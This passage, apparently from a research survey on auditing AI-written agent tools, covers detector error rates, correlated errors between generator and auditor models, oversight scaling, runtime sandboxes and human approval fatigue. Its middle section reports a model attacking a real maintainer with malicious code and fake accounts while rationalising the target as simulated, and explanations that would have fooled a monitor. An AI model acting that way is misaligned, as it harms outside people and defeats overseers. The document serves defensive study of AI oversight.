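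Running a skill also didn't prevent mistakes in weighing the evidence. One harmless skill for looking up research had a sandbox score of 27.5, below the threshold of 35, and the system's report described the skill's installation command as benign. But the same report also cited that command as remote code execution and gave a final verdict of malicious, with a score of 92.

### How far to trust the labels

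All of these error rates depend on the skills being labeled correctly. Yang and colleagues checked two collections of marketplace skills by hand. In the first, they confirmed 95 of 157 skills as malicious. In the second, the 703 marketplace skills in MalSkillBench, they removed duplicates and confirmed 148 of the remaining 193 as malicious.

Human reviewers had already approved both collections, so this is partly a disagreement about what "malicious" means. Yang and colleagues call a skill malicious only if there is evidence that its author meant to compromise the user. They call it "risky" if its purpose is legitimate but its behavior could do harm, and "suspicious" if they can't tell what the author intended. They left risky and suspicious skills out of the test because the detectors don't distinguish them.

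That is a sensible way to test malware scanners, but it removes the cases most like the tools an agent writes. An agent's overly broad deletion tool, for example, would be labeled "risky". At least one benchmark keeps a middle category. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) lists SkillGuard-Bench, whose 581 packages are labeled benign, suspicious or malicious.

Models made some of the labels in MalSkillBench. For attacks in code, the benchmark relies mostly on system logs, which show whether a skill connected to the attacker's address. Attacks in instructions often leave no such trace, so their labels depend on GPT-5.4-mini's judgment. Two of the tested detectors use the same model. If the model can't recognize a certain kind of harmful instruction, skills with that kind of instruction never enter the benchmark, and those two detectors look better than they are.

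Two researchers checked 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label. This is good evidence that the skills in the benchmark belong there, but the check can't show which skills the judge wrongly rejected. The overlap didn't determine the ranking, since Sentry's scanner ran on a Claude model and caught the most. EVOLVE's human check could find both kinds of error because it also covered tools that the model had judged differently.

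The choice of malicious skills can also make a test too easy. Public scanners had already flagged every malicious skill in SkillVetBench, so it contains none that all of them missed. Wang and colleagues excluded all 34 skills that one source labeled malicious and another harmless. This avoids scoring detectors against doubtful labels but probably also removes some of the hardest cases.

Researchers often check the labels of harmless skills less carefully than those of malicious ones. For their harmless examples, Guo and colleagues chose the most downloaded skills that had passed ClawHub's own screening. Two-thirds of the harmless skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' collection came from a curated list, with no separate security check. Some of an auditor's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct.

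Wrong labels also limit how low an error rate a test can measure. Suppose 1% of the skills labeled harmless are malicious. A perfect auditor would flag them all and appear to have a false positive rate of about 1%. Such a test couldn't confirm a rate of 0.4%, no matter how many skills it included.

### From error rates to alarms

A real library probably contains a much smaller share of dangerous tools than these benchmarks do. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 generated tools, of which 50 are destructive. The table applies error rates from four tests to this example. None of the tests measured the auditing of generated tools, so the results only illustrate the arithmetic.

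| Source of the rates | Miss rate | False positive rate | Destructive tools caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's reviewer | 17% | 0.4% | 41 | 40 | 51% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 46 | 630 | 7% |
| Sentry's scanner | 1.6% | 23.4% | 49 | 2,300 | 2% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 4.4% | 62.4% | 48 | 6,200 | 0.8% |

At auto mode's rates, an auditor would catch about 41 of the 50 destructive tools (50 × 0.83) and raise about 40 false alarms on the other 9,950 (9,950 × 0.004), so about half of the tools it blocked would be destructive. The word-frequency classifier would catch six or seven more destructive tools but raise about 6,200 false alarms. If a person spent two minutes on each false alarm, auto mode's would take 80 minutes to review and the classifier's more than 200 hours.

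On a set that is 77% malicious, like its own benchmark, the classifier's precision would be 84% with the same error rates.

The uncertainty from small samples also matters more here. SkillVetBench's judge raised no false alarms on 22 harmless skills, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 13%. Among 9,950 harmless tools, that could mean from zero to nearly 1,300 false alarms. At auto mode's 17% miss rate, with an interval of 9% to 30%, the auditor would admit between 5 and 15 destructive tools.

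How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. If a person has to review every blocked tool, 630 false alarms may be too many to review carefully. If the generator writes another version instead, a false alarm may take only a few seconds and some computing. The user might then accept a 6% rate, provided that rewriting doesn't break sound tools, as it did in some of the repair experiments.

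An operator can measure false alarms by reviewing the tools the auditor blocked. Misses are much harder to find. At auto mode's rates, about nine destructive tools would be among the roughly 9,900 that the auditor admitted. Someone who carefully checked 1,000 of those at random would find about one on average, with around a 40% chance of finding none. Establishing a miss rate through spot checks would therefore take too much work. Measuring it requires a separate test set of tools known to be destructive and similar to the ones the agent writes, and none of the benchmarks above provides one.

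## Whether one model can reliably check another

The error rates so far are for auditors working alone. Someone who runs an agent needs to know how often the auditor catches dangers that the generator missed. If both models overlook the same dangers, the auditor adds little, however well it scores on average.

### Why a separate check can help

Judging code can be easier than writing it. The generator has to satisfy the request, get the code to run and keep it safe, while the auditor can concentrate on safety. The auditor also has no task of its own that rejecting the code would delay.

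An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led to an unusually direct test of whether one model can reliably check another. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise there, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

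Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment just before the attack. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs, Mythos 5 then resumed the task on a simulated internet. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

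After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they called an attack harmful. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it suspected that the researchers were testing its alignment.

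The same model, with the same information, could therefore recognize a danger that it had ignored while working. This is good evidence for a separate check, but the result depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

### Knowing about a risk and spotting it

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the same gap in more ordinary tasks. It bases three tests on each of 328 transcripts in which an agent did something risky in a simulated environment.

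In one test, the model read a short description of an agent's actions and judged whether they were risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk wanted more space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. In another test, the model made the same judgment from the full transcript. In the last, it took over the task just before the risky step.

| Test | Share passed by the nine models |
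|---|---|
| Recognize the risk in a short description | Over 98% |
| Spot it in the full transcript | 60–88%, average 78% |
| Avoid it when acting | 5–26%, average 13% |

The paper's abstract puts the drop between the first two rows at more than 23%, but its averages imply 20 to 22 percentage points.

That drop suggests that an auditor could miss risks in a long piece of code, since a model can correctly state that deleting unchecked files is dangerous and still overlook that danger among the details of a transcript. The drop from 78% to 13%, however, supports using a separate auditor, because the models spotted far more risks when reading transcripts than they avoided when acting as agents.

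The second gap is probably exaggerated. Tang and colleagues chose only transcripts in which agents had already gone wrong, so a model could have passed the first two tests by calling every case risky. To pass the last test, it needed the top safety score from a judge model.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed the same gaps as the others. Across all the models, the gap between spotting and avoiding risks did not shrink as general ability rose. These models date from 2023 to early 2025. Opus 5.5's record in the AISI experiments may mean that newer models act more consistently with what they know, or only that they are better at recognizing tests.

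Tang and colleagues then used the gap to make the agent safer. They had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action and send back objections until the action looked safe or the agent ran out of attempts. Before each review, they condensed the transcript into the kind of short description that models judge well. On average across eight models, the agent handled 69% of cases safely, up from 14%.

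Giving the agent a safety instruction, with no reviewer, raised the average to 45%. A safety instruction also helped in Shao and colleagues' experiments with planted code. DeepSeek-R1 reached 69% with the instruction alone and 78% with the reviewer. A reviewer that shares the agent's model can prevent many mistakes, but part of the benefit comes simply from prompting a model to consider safety. These figures also don't measure false alarms, because the tests contained no harmless cases.

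### What a fresh conversation carries over

Auditing in a separate call removes the pressure to finish the task, but the auditor can still pick up the generator's mistakes from the material it reads. In the AISI experiments, the model that answered questions read a summary written by the working model. With few additions to that summary, Mythos 5 often got the direct question wrong too.

The model's explanations were poor. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but people who use these assistants keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every model they questioned used some of them. All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

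Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated as the task went on, even though the evidence for this had not grown. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

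A model's explanations of its actions can also mislead a monitor that reads them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the model's explanations justified what it did. This supports the decision in Claude Code to hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer. An auditor that receives only a tool's code and the user's request is better protected, though the code's comments and function names are also the generator's description of what it wrote.

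### When two models make the same mistake

Two checks in a row can fail together. Let A be the generator checking its own work and B the auditor:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses given that A missed)

Suppose models A and B each overlook 10% of dangerous tools. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of dangerous tools get past both models (10% × 10%). If B overlooks 60% of the tools that A overlooked, 6% get past both (10% × 60%), six times as many. The table shows the second case for 1,000 dangerous tools.

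| | A notices the danger | A misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B notices the danger | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| B misses it | 40 | 60 | 100 |

B misses 100 tools in total whether or not its mistakes overlap with A's. Testing B alone would show a 10% miss rate in both cases, so an operator would have to run both models on the same dangerous tools to discover any overlap.

A standard measure of overlap, error consistency, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

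κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

In the example, the models are both right or both wrong on 920 of the 1,000 tools, so the observed share is 0.92. For two independent models with 90% accuracy, the expected share would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That makes κ = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 means the models make mistakes independently and 1 means they make mistakes on the same tools.

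Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

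Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models again had more mistakes in common.

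The 60% that Kim and colleagues report is how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the formula is the chance that B is wrong given that A is. When the only possible verdicts are safe and unsafe, two models that are both wrong always agree. Their results, like those of Goel and colleagues, make it implausible that models' errors are independent, but neither study measures how much the errors of a model that writes tools overlap with those of the model that audits them.

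Reviews of AI-written code on GitHub could in principle supply that number. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the CodAGE dataset to find 2.8 million proposed code changes written by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. An identifiable AI product reviewed 248,641 of them. In 208,145 cases, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it, and in 45,269 a different product did. Some changes received both kinds of review.

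Self-review in this loose sense is thus by far more common, though the rate varies by product. GitHub's Copilot reviewed 96% of the AI-reviewed changes it had written, while other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's.

The reviews show no obvious sign that products reviewed their own code more leniently. Three of the four products with enough data left 58–65% more comments per change on their own code than on other products' code, although a minority of heavily commented changes accounted for most of the difference. More comments don't mean better reviews, and the changes being compared may have differed.

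Selvanayagam and Ghaleb can't measure shared blind spots, because public records don't show which defects the code contained or which models the products used. Two products may run on the same model, and one product may use several. They propose planting known defects in code and comparing reviewers that use the same model, a related one or an independent one. Running this experiment on generated tools would supply the missing term in the formula.

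### Same model or another family

Using the same model as generator and auditor is simple, and it helped in Tang and colleagues' experiments and in EVOLVE. But if the model misunderstands something as the generator, it is likely to misunderstand it as the auditor too.

Using a different model from the same company only partly reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each shared characteristic adds to the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. A shared base architecture, which they could identify only on the larger leaderboard, added nearly 8. These effects are small beside the average rates of 42% and 60%, so most of the overlap remains even when the models come from different companies.

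A different brand does not guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. L3M uses an auditor from another model family, which should still have somewhat different blind spots, but the operator has to check this by comparing the two models' mistakes.

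Judges also tend to be more lenient toward models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The study did not establish the cause of this correlation.

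### A stronger or weaker auditor

An auditor's capability can matter more than how much it differs from the generator. The share of dangerous tools that both models miss can never exceed the share that the auditor misses alone. In the earlier example, both models missed 6%. An auditor that missed only 4% of all dangerous tools would do better, even if the generator missed all the same ones. More capable models may make more similar mistakes and still let fewer dangerous tools through.

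*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared three current models from one family: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, from strongest to weakest. Each reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the project and run their own tests. Each model worked at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

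| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Every model did better at higher effort settings, and the differences between models were small at the high setting. Haiku accepted 28 of the 55 wrong changes at about one-fifteenth of Opus's cost, while Opus accepted 25. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. Medium effort was nearly as good as high effort for Opus, but Shen and colleagues couldn't show this for the smaller models.

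Even the best setting accepted almost half of the wrong changes, far more than the 14% of flawed first drafts that EVOLVE's judge missed. Two likely reasons are that ordinary tests had already removed the easier mistakes, as they would for a generated tool that passes its functional tests, and that the standard was harsh. A model that compared the stricter tests with the original requests found that 32 of the 55 failures involved behavior the request may not have required, and only 6 involved behavior it clearly required. Some of the acceptances may have been right. The wrong changes were also ordinary bugs, and few would have destroyed anything. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review.

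Opus made mistakes even when it was familiar with the code. When asked to write the official fixes from the problem descriptions alone, it reproduced about two-thirds of the changed lines that were not in the descriptions, which suggests that it had seen many of the fixes in training. It accepted 71% of wrong changes in reviews where its memory of the fix seemed to decide the verdict, compared with 46% in the others. Opus may have relied on memory in the harder cases, which could explain the difference. But if memory was the cause, models trained on the same public code could share this weakness, whichever company made them.

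Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overestimated their accuracy because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. When it judged stronger models, it underestimated their accuracy because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. An auditor weaker than the generator could therefore raise many false alarms as well as miss dangers.

The outlook is worse if the generator is trying to get harmful code accepted. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between models of different strengths, including one in which a writer hides a flaw in a program and a checker looks for it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If G is the checker's score at the game and H the writer's, the checker's chance of winning is:

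P(checker wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

A checker rated 400 points below the writer at the game has about a 9% chance of winning. General ability improves skill by different amounts in different games, so Engels and colleagues fitted a line relating the two for each role. In the code game, greater general ability helped writers much more than checkers. In a debate game, where the checker judges an argument between two models, it helped the checker but made no difference to the debaters.

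From these lines, they estimated that oversight of a model 400 points ahead in general ability would succeed 52% of the time in debate and 10% of the time in the code game, if the overseers could work through a chain of intermediate models.

The 10% success rate for oversight should be read with caution. Stronger writers won the code game more often because more of their programs met the game's technical requirements. Among programs that met them, those by stronger writers were no more likely to deceive the checker. Even the strongest writers did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest checkers, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% figure. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. *SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) found the same general pattern. Detection of malicious skills depended heavily on how strong the scanner was relative to the model that wrote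 them, although a small model trained specifically for the task matched a much stronger one.

If the generator isn't trying to deceive its operator, the evidence suggests that the auditor's capability and effort matter most, followed by whether its mistakes differ from the generator's. An operator who suspects deception has more reason to use a different model as the auditor, because a copy may share the generator's aims as well as its blind spots.

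### Whether the stated reasons can be trusted

An auditor usually explains its verdict, and the explanation may determine what happens next. For example, EVOLVE's auditor writes repairs based on its own report, and a user may rely on an explanation when deciding whether to overrule a rejection.

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts check explanations from four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The models had judged 64 pairs of C functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. All the vulnerable versions had the same type of flaw, the use of memory that the program had already released.

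The paper's headline result is that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In its detailed figures, which cover all verdicts, right and wrong, only 19% to 34% of the explanations relied on claims about the code that nobody could verify from the material provided. Sonnet 5 was the only model that often cited outside facts, such as earlier security reports. It did so in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

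More worryingly, the models seldom identified the actual flaw. Their verdicts were right 46–60% of the time, when a coin toss would have scored 50%, and they named the correct type of flaw in only 3–16% of vulnerable functions. Many of the correct verdicts must have been luck. This may also help explain the paper's finding that flawed reasoning was as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones.

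The reasons a model gives for its verdicts seem more reliable when the model is good at the task. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, the three Claude models rejected wrong changes 205 times, and most of those rejections named the defect that the stricter tests had found. Two of those models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, also judged whether the rejections named the defect, and no person checked their judgments. Most of the 27 rejections of correct changes objected to behavior that the official fix shared.

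*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. A group of models looked for defects in the reasoning of another model, which solved 80% of a set of competition problems. The group flagged about one defect per solution when the final answer was right and nearly five when it was wrong. For fatal defects, the averages were 0.17 and 2.31. A correct verdict from a capable model is therefore some evidence of sound reasoning, but far from a guarantee.

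A second model that reads the first model's explanation doesn't reliably catch its errors. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an outdated comment in a program wrongly implied that a function released some memory. The first model accepted the comment. It correctly called the program vulnerable but pointed to the wrong line. A second model that judged the explanation also accepted the comment. A generated tool wrongly described as deleting only temporary files could mislead an auditor in the same way. Liu and Gao measured a similar deference to reassuring scanner reports.

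Hu and colleagues address this by making the model's explanation easier to check. Their system, VERA, requires the model to fill in a structured record of which variables matter, where the program allocates, uses and releases memory, what it assumes about other functions, and which rule the code breaks. Ordinary software checks much of this record against the code, for instance by confirming that a variable exists, and language models check only the parts that require interpretation. VERA exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that a model judging free-form explanations had missed. The published rules cover memory errors in C, so auditing destructive tools would require different ones.

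A model's reasons for approving something deserve particular suspicion. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a legal citation pointed to the wrong page. In several of the failures it describes, GPT-5 approved the citation and said the page contained specific supporting words that weren't there. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. An auditor that says it has confirmed a tool can't access anything outside its permitted folder could be making the same kind of mistake.

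Counting only verdicts hides cases where an auditor rejects a bad tool for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether models notice that a cited document is out of date, credits a judge with a catch only if it gives that reason. Under the same rule, an auditor would get no credit for rejecting an overly broad deletion tool because of an imaginary flaw in its log files. That rejection would stop the tool once, but a repair based on it would leave the deletion as broad as before.

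## Limiting harm from tools that pass the audit

An auditor that reads each tool once, before its first use, will approve some dangerous tools by mistake. It will also approve tools that are safe when it reads them but do harm later, and better code reading can't prevent that.

### What one reading cannot settle

An auditor can't learn from the deletion tool's code which folder the agent will choose or who owns the files in it. A folder that belongs to one person in March may also hold a whole team's work by June. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent writes a tool for uploading and sharing files during a harmless task and later reuses it on sensitive material. A tool can also carry access keys or file paths from the task it was written for into a task for someone else.

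Agents also revise their tools after failures, and Lin and colleagues argue that static analysis can't keep pace with code that changes constantly. When a person approves a build script, L3M stores a hash, a short code computed from the script's exact contents, and any later edit cancels the approval.

Hashing only the tool would not be enough, because tools often run other code. Wu and colleagues, who developed Caper, give the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing the files a build has produced. A separate file in the project determines what the command removes, so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. L3M's hash therefore also covers the files a build script includes and the scripts it calls. It can't cover outside data, such as the source that switched from percentages to decimals and broke one of Amazon's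 tools.

### Safe tools that are dangerous together

Suppose a library contains a tool that reads files and another that sends email. Neither has a flaw, but an agent that uses one after the other can send private files to a stranger. Lin and colleagues call this capability composition, and they consider it infeasible to check every combination in advance. EVOLVE's library of 84 tools, for example, contains 3,486 possible pairs and 95,284 groups of three, before counting the different inputs each tool can receive.

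*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) reports a scan of a public registry for pairs of agent skills that are safe individually but risky together. People checked a sample of the flagged pairs, and after weighting, 18.2% were real risks, which implies about 14,000 risky pairs in that registry. A scanner that reads one skill at a time would miss them all. But blocking every flagged pair would be a poor solution, since more than four out of five were false alarms.

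The model behind the agent also affects whether such a pair does harm. In one set of tests, the combined skills could download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused to begin.

The 14,000 figure comes from a marketplace with many authors, so we can't use it to predict how many risky pairs a self-written library would contain. But the problem doesn't require a hostile author. The study recommends checking combinations at installation, which is manageable for pairs. Adding an 85th tool to EVOLVE's library creates 84 new pairs, but it also creates 3,486 new groups of three.

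### Running tools to see where data goes

Running a tool can reveal some of what its code leaves uncertain. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, which tests tools offered through the Model Context Protocol. It plants unique marker values in files, in the tool's inputs and in environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts, often including passwords). It then calls the tool and searches for the markers in the text that the agent's model would read. A match is direct evidence that the tool passes data from that source to the model, and the agent could then send that data elsewhere.

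SandScope completed a basic scan of 35 out of 100 popular repositories. Most of the others failed to build or start. In a deeper pass, it reran 33 of the 35 and found 60 such flows in 12 of them. Tan and colleagues emphasize that these are not verified vulnerabilities. One tool returned a planted value from its environment, which could have been a password in real use. Another repeated an invalid input in its error message, as many harmless programs do.

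SandScope also found network activity in four repositories whose tool descriptions gave no sign of it. The descriptions may have been incomplete, or SandScope may have misclassified them. In either case, an auditor that relied on the descriptions would have missed the activity.

These results are of little use for destructive tools, because SandScope keeps its deeper pass safe by skipping tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete, write or run things. Like Caper, it also can't prove that a tool is safe, because it checks only what happens on the calls it makes.

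### Judging each effect as it happens

Checking a tool while it runs removes the need to guess its inputs. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that does this below the level of tools, by checking system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file, delete it or contact another computer. The system holds each request until it has decided whether to allow it. If it refuses, only that step fails, and the rest of the tool can often continue.

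A typical task in the experiments involved about 28,000 decisions, far too many for a language model to make. A fixed list of 60 permissions settled 96.7% of them, and saved verdicts from earlier in the task settled nearly all the rest, leaving an average of 7.8 requests for the model. The model judges whether each request is safe and whether the task needs it. It has to be more certain that a request is safe when the need is less obvious.

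Joos and Pradel tested this on 340 attacks hidden in ordinary programming tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna as both the agent and the judge. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that took effect from 99.4% to 10.6%. The most relevant attacks for a tool library are the 85 in which a tool performed its described function but also secretly did something harmful. All 85 succeeded without protection, and six succeeded with AgentBouncer. On tasks without an attack, the agent solved about as many with AgentBouncer as without it, but the average time rose from 60 to 108 seconds.

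The researchers then removed the model and refused everything not on the fixed list. This stopped every attack, but the share of tasks solved fell from 72.9% to 8.2%, mainly because the list didn't allow the agent to write to the project's files. A longer list would have worked better. But Joos and Pradel argue that a list broad enough for every task would also allow actions that are harmful in some tasks, such as changing the commands that run whenever a user opens a terminal.

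Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that look harmless on their own, such as reading a settings file. The judge also doesn't see what a program writes into a file, and it can miss effects that occur only after the task has ended. If someone alters a script after AgentBouncer has allowed it to run, the saved verdict can let the altered script run too, although any new kind of request it makes still needs approval.

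All of these were attacks, and the study didn't test a well-meant tool that deletes too much, which would probably be harder to catch. If the user has asked for more disk space, deleting old files can look safe and necessary.

### Limiting what a tool can reach

L3M sets limits in advance on the damage a tool can do, whatever its code contains. The agent holds tokens that each grant one kind of access within a fixed range, such as changing files in certain folders or contacting certain websites. A tool that the agent writes can use only the tokens the agent already has. The agent writes its tools in Lean, a programming language that can check such rules automatically, and L3M refuses to load a tool that uses the network without declaring it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes another system based on this principle, where an agent can change what it asks for without changing what it is allowed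 to affect.

If the deletion tool has access only to the exports folder, it can't delete files anywhere else, even if the agent calls it with the wrong folder name. It can still delete the wrong files in the exports folder. Eisenach and colleagues proved many of L3M's individual checks mathematically, but they acknowledge having no proof that the checks together fully confine a malicious program.

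The limits reduce how many tasks an agent solves. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through typed commands, an agent that could run arbitrary commands in L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts. When it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code with no permission checks solved 59.5%, though Eisenach and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to L3M being an untuned first version.

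Tokens don't prevent dangerous combinations by themselves. If a user gives one agent access to both private source code and the whole internet, its tools can combine the two, and L3M won't object. Eisenach and colleagues suggest dividing such work between two agents. One reads the private code and has no network access. The other searches the web and knows about the code only from the first agent's messages. If those messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, this limits how much can leak:

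I(S; E | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

S is the private code, M is the set of messages, E is everything the web agent sends out, and Z is public information. The left side measures how much E reveals about S, and H measures how much information the messages can carry. With 100 bytes of messages, at most 800 bits can leak, which is enough for a password but not for a large program. L3M doesn't yet enforce this bound, which fails if information can also pass between the agents in another way, such as through message timing.

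### Barrier or adviser

In AgentBouncer and Caper, the model's verdict is the barrier, so a harmful action takes effect if the model wrongly allows it. Eisenach and colleagues treat L3M's reviewer as an extra layer of defense and the tokens as the actual boundary. The reviewer's main purpose is to save human attention by settling most cases without a person.

The best argument for their view is that a model can be mistaken or misled, while a token has the same limits no matter what text the model has read. L3M's own test illustrates the risk. The reviewer objected to about a third of commands at first, but after hearing the agent's defense, it accepted about nine out of ten of those it reconsidered. The published results don't show whether many of the objections were false alarms or the agent talked the reviewer out of correct ones. The paper also borrows the idea of pairing models from different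 families, but this test used two Claude models, with Sonnet 4.6 reviewing the actions of Opus 5.

The best argument for a barrier is that nobody can set precise limits in advance for open-ended work, as AgentBouncer's fixed-list test showed. Advice can also come too late. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo any mistakes. When both ran inside Claude Code, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 6.9% with Caper. In 36 of the 102 YoloFS runs, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those ended in harm. An agent also can't take back a password it has already sent.

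The two positions overlap. L3M's reviewer can stop an action unless a person or a preset answer overrules it, and AgentBouncer decides most requests with a fixed list. Where someone can define a limit in advance, a fixed limit is the better protection because it works as well on a tool's thousandth call as on its first. The auditor is still needed for everything the limit allows, and what it misses there can do real damage.

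### Handing the decision to a person

A person may know things that the auditor can't find out, such as whether a colleague still needs a file. But the high approval rates for Claude Code's prompts suggest that many people approve requests out of habit. Security researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying attention after dozens of prompts about harmless commands. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

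*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. These prompts typically show a command but not its effects, so a request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

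Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one kind of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not significant. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much they used agents. These habits are self-reported, and actual behavior may be worse.

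### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic measured how people actually respond to permission prompts in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it would measure. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

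| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Having the testers check everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because they blocked just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

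Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since the rate was low even at the start, most testers were probably not reading the prompts closely at any point. They also had little reason to, because the project was not theirs and a mistake would not affect them.

The study is therefore good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that careful human review is worse than auto mode. None of the testers was assigned to look for dangerous commands, and they saw the text of a command without a report of its effects. Each tester faced only one planted command, which was always dangerous, so the results also don't show whether people or auto mode block harmless actions more often. The danger was visible in the command's text, so the 89% doesn't apply to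 an ordinary-looking command that runs a harmful tool. Auto mode's reviewer did much worse in Wu and colleagues' tests of that situation, though with a different model.

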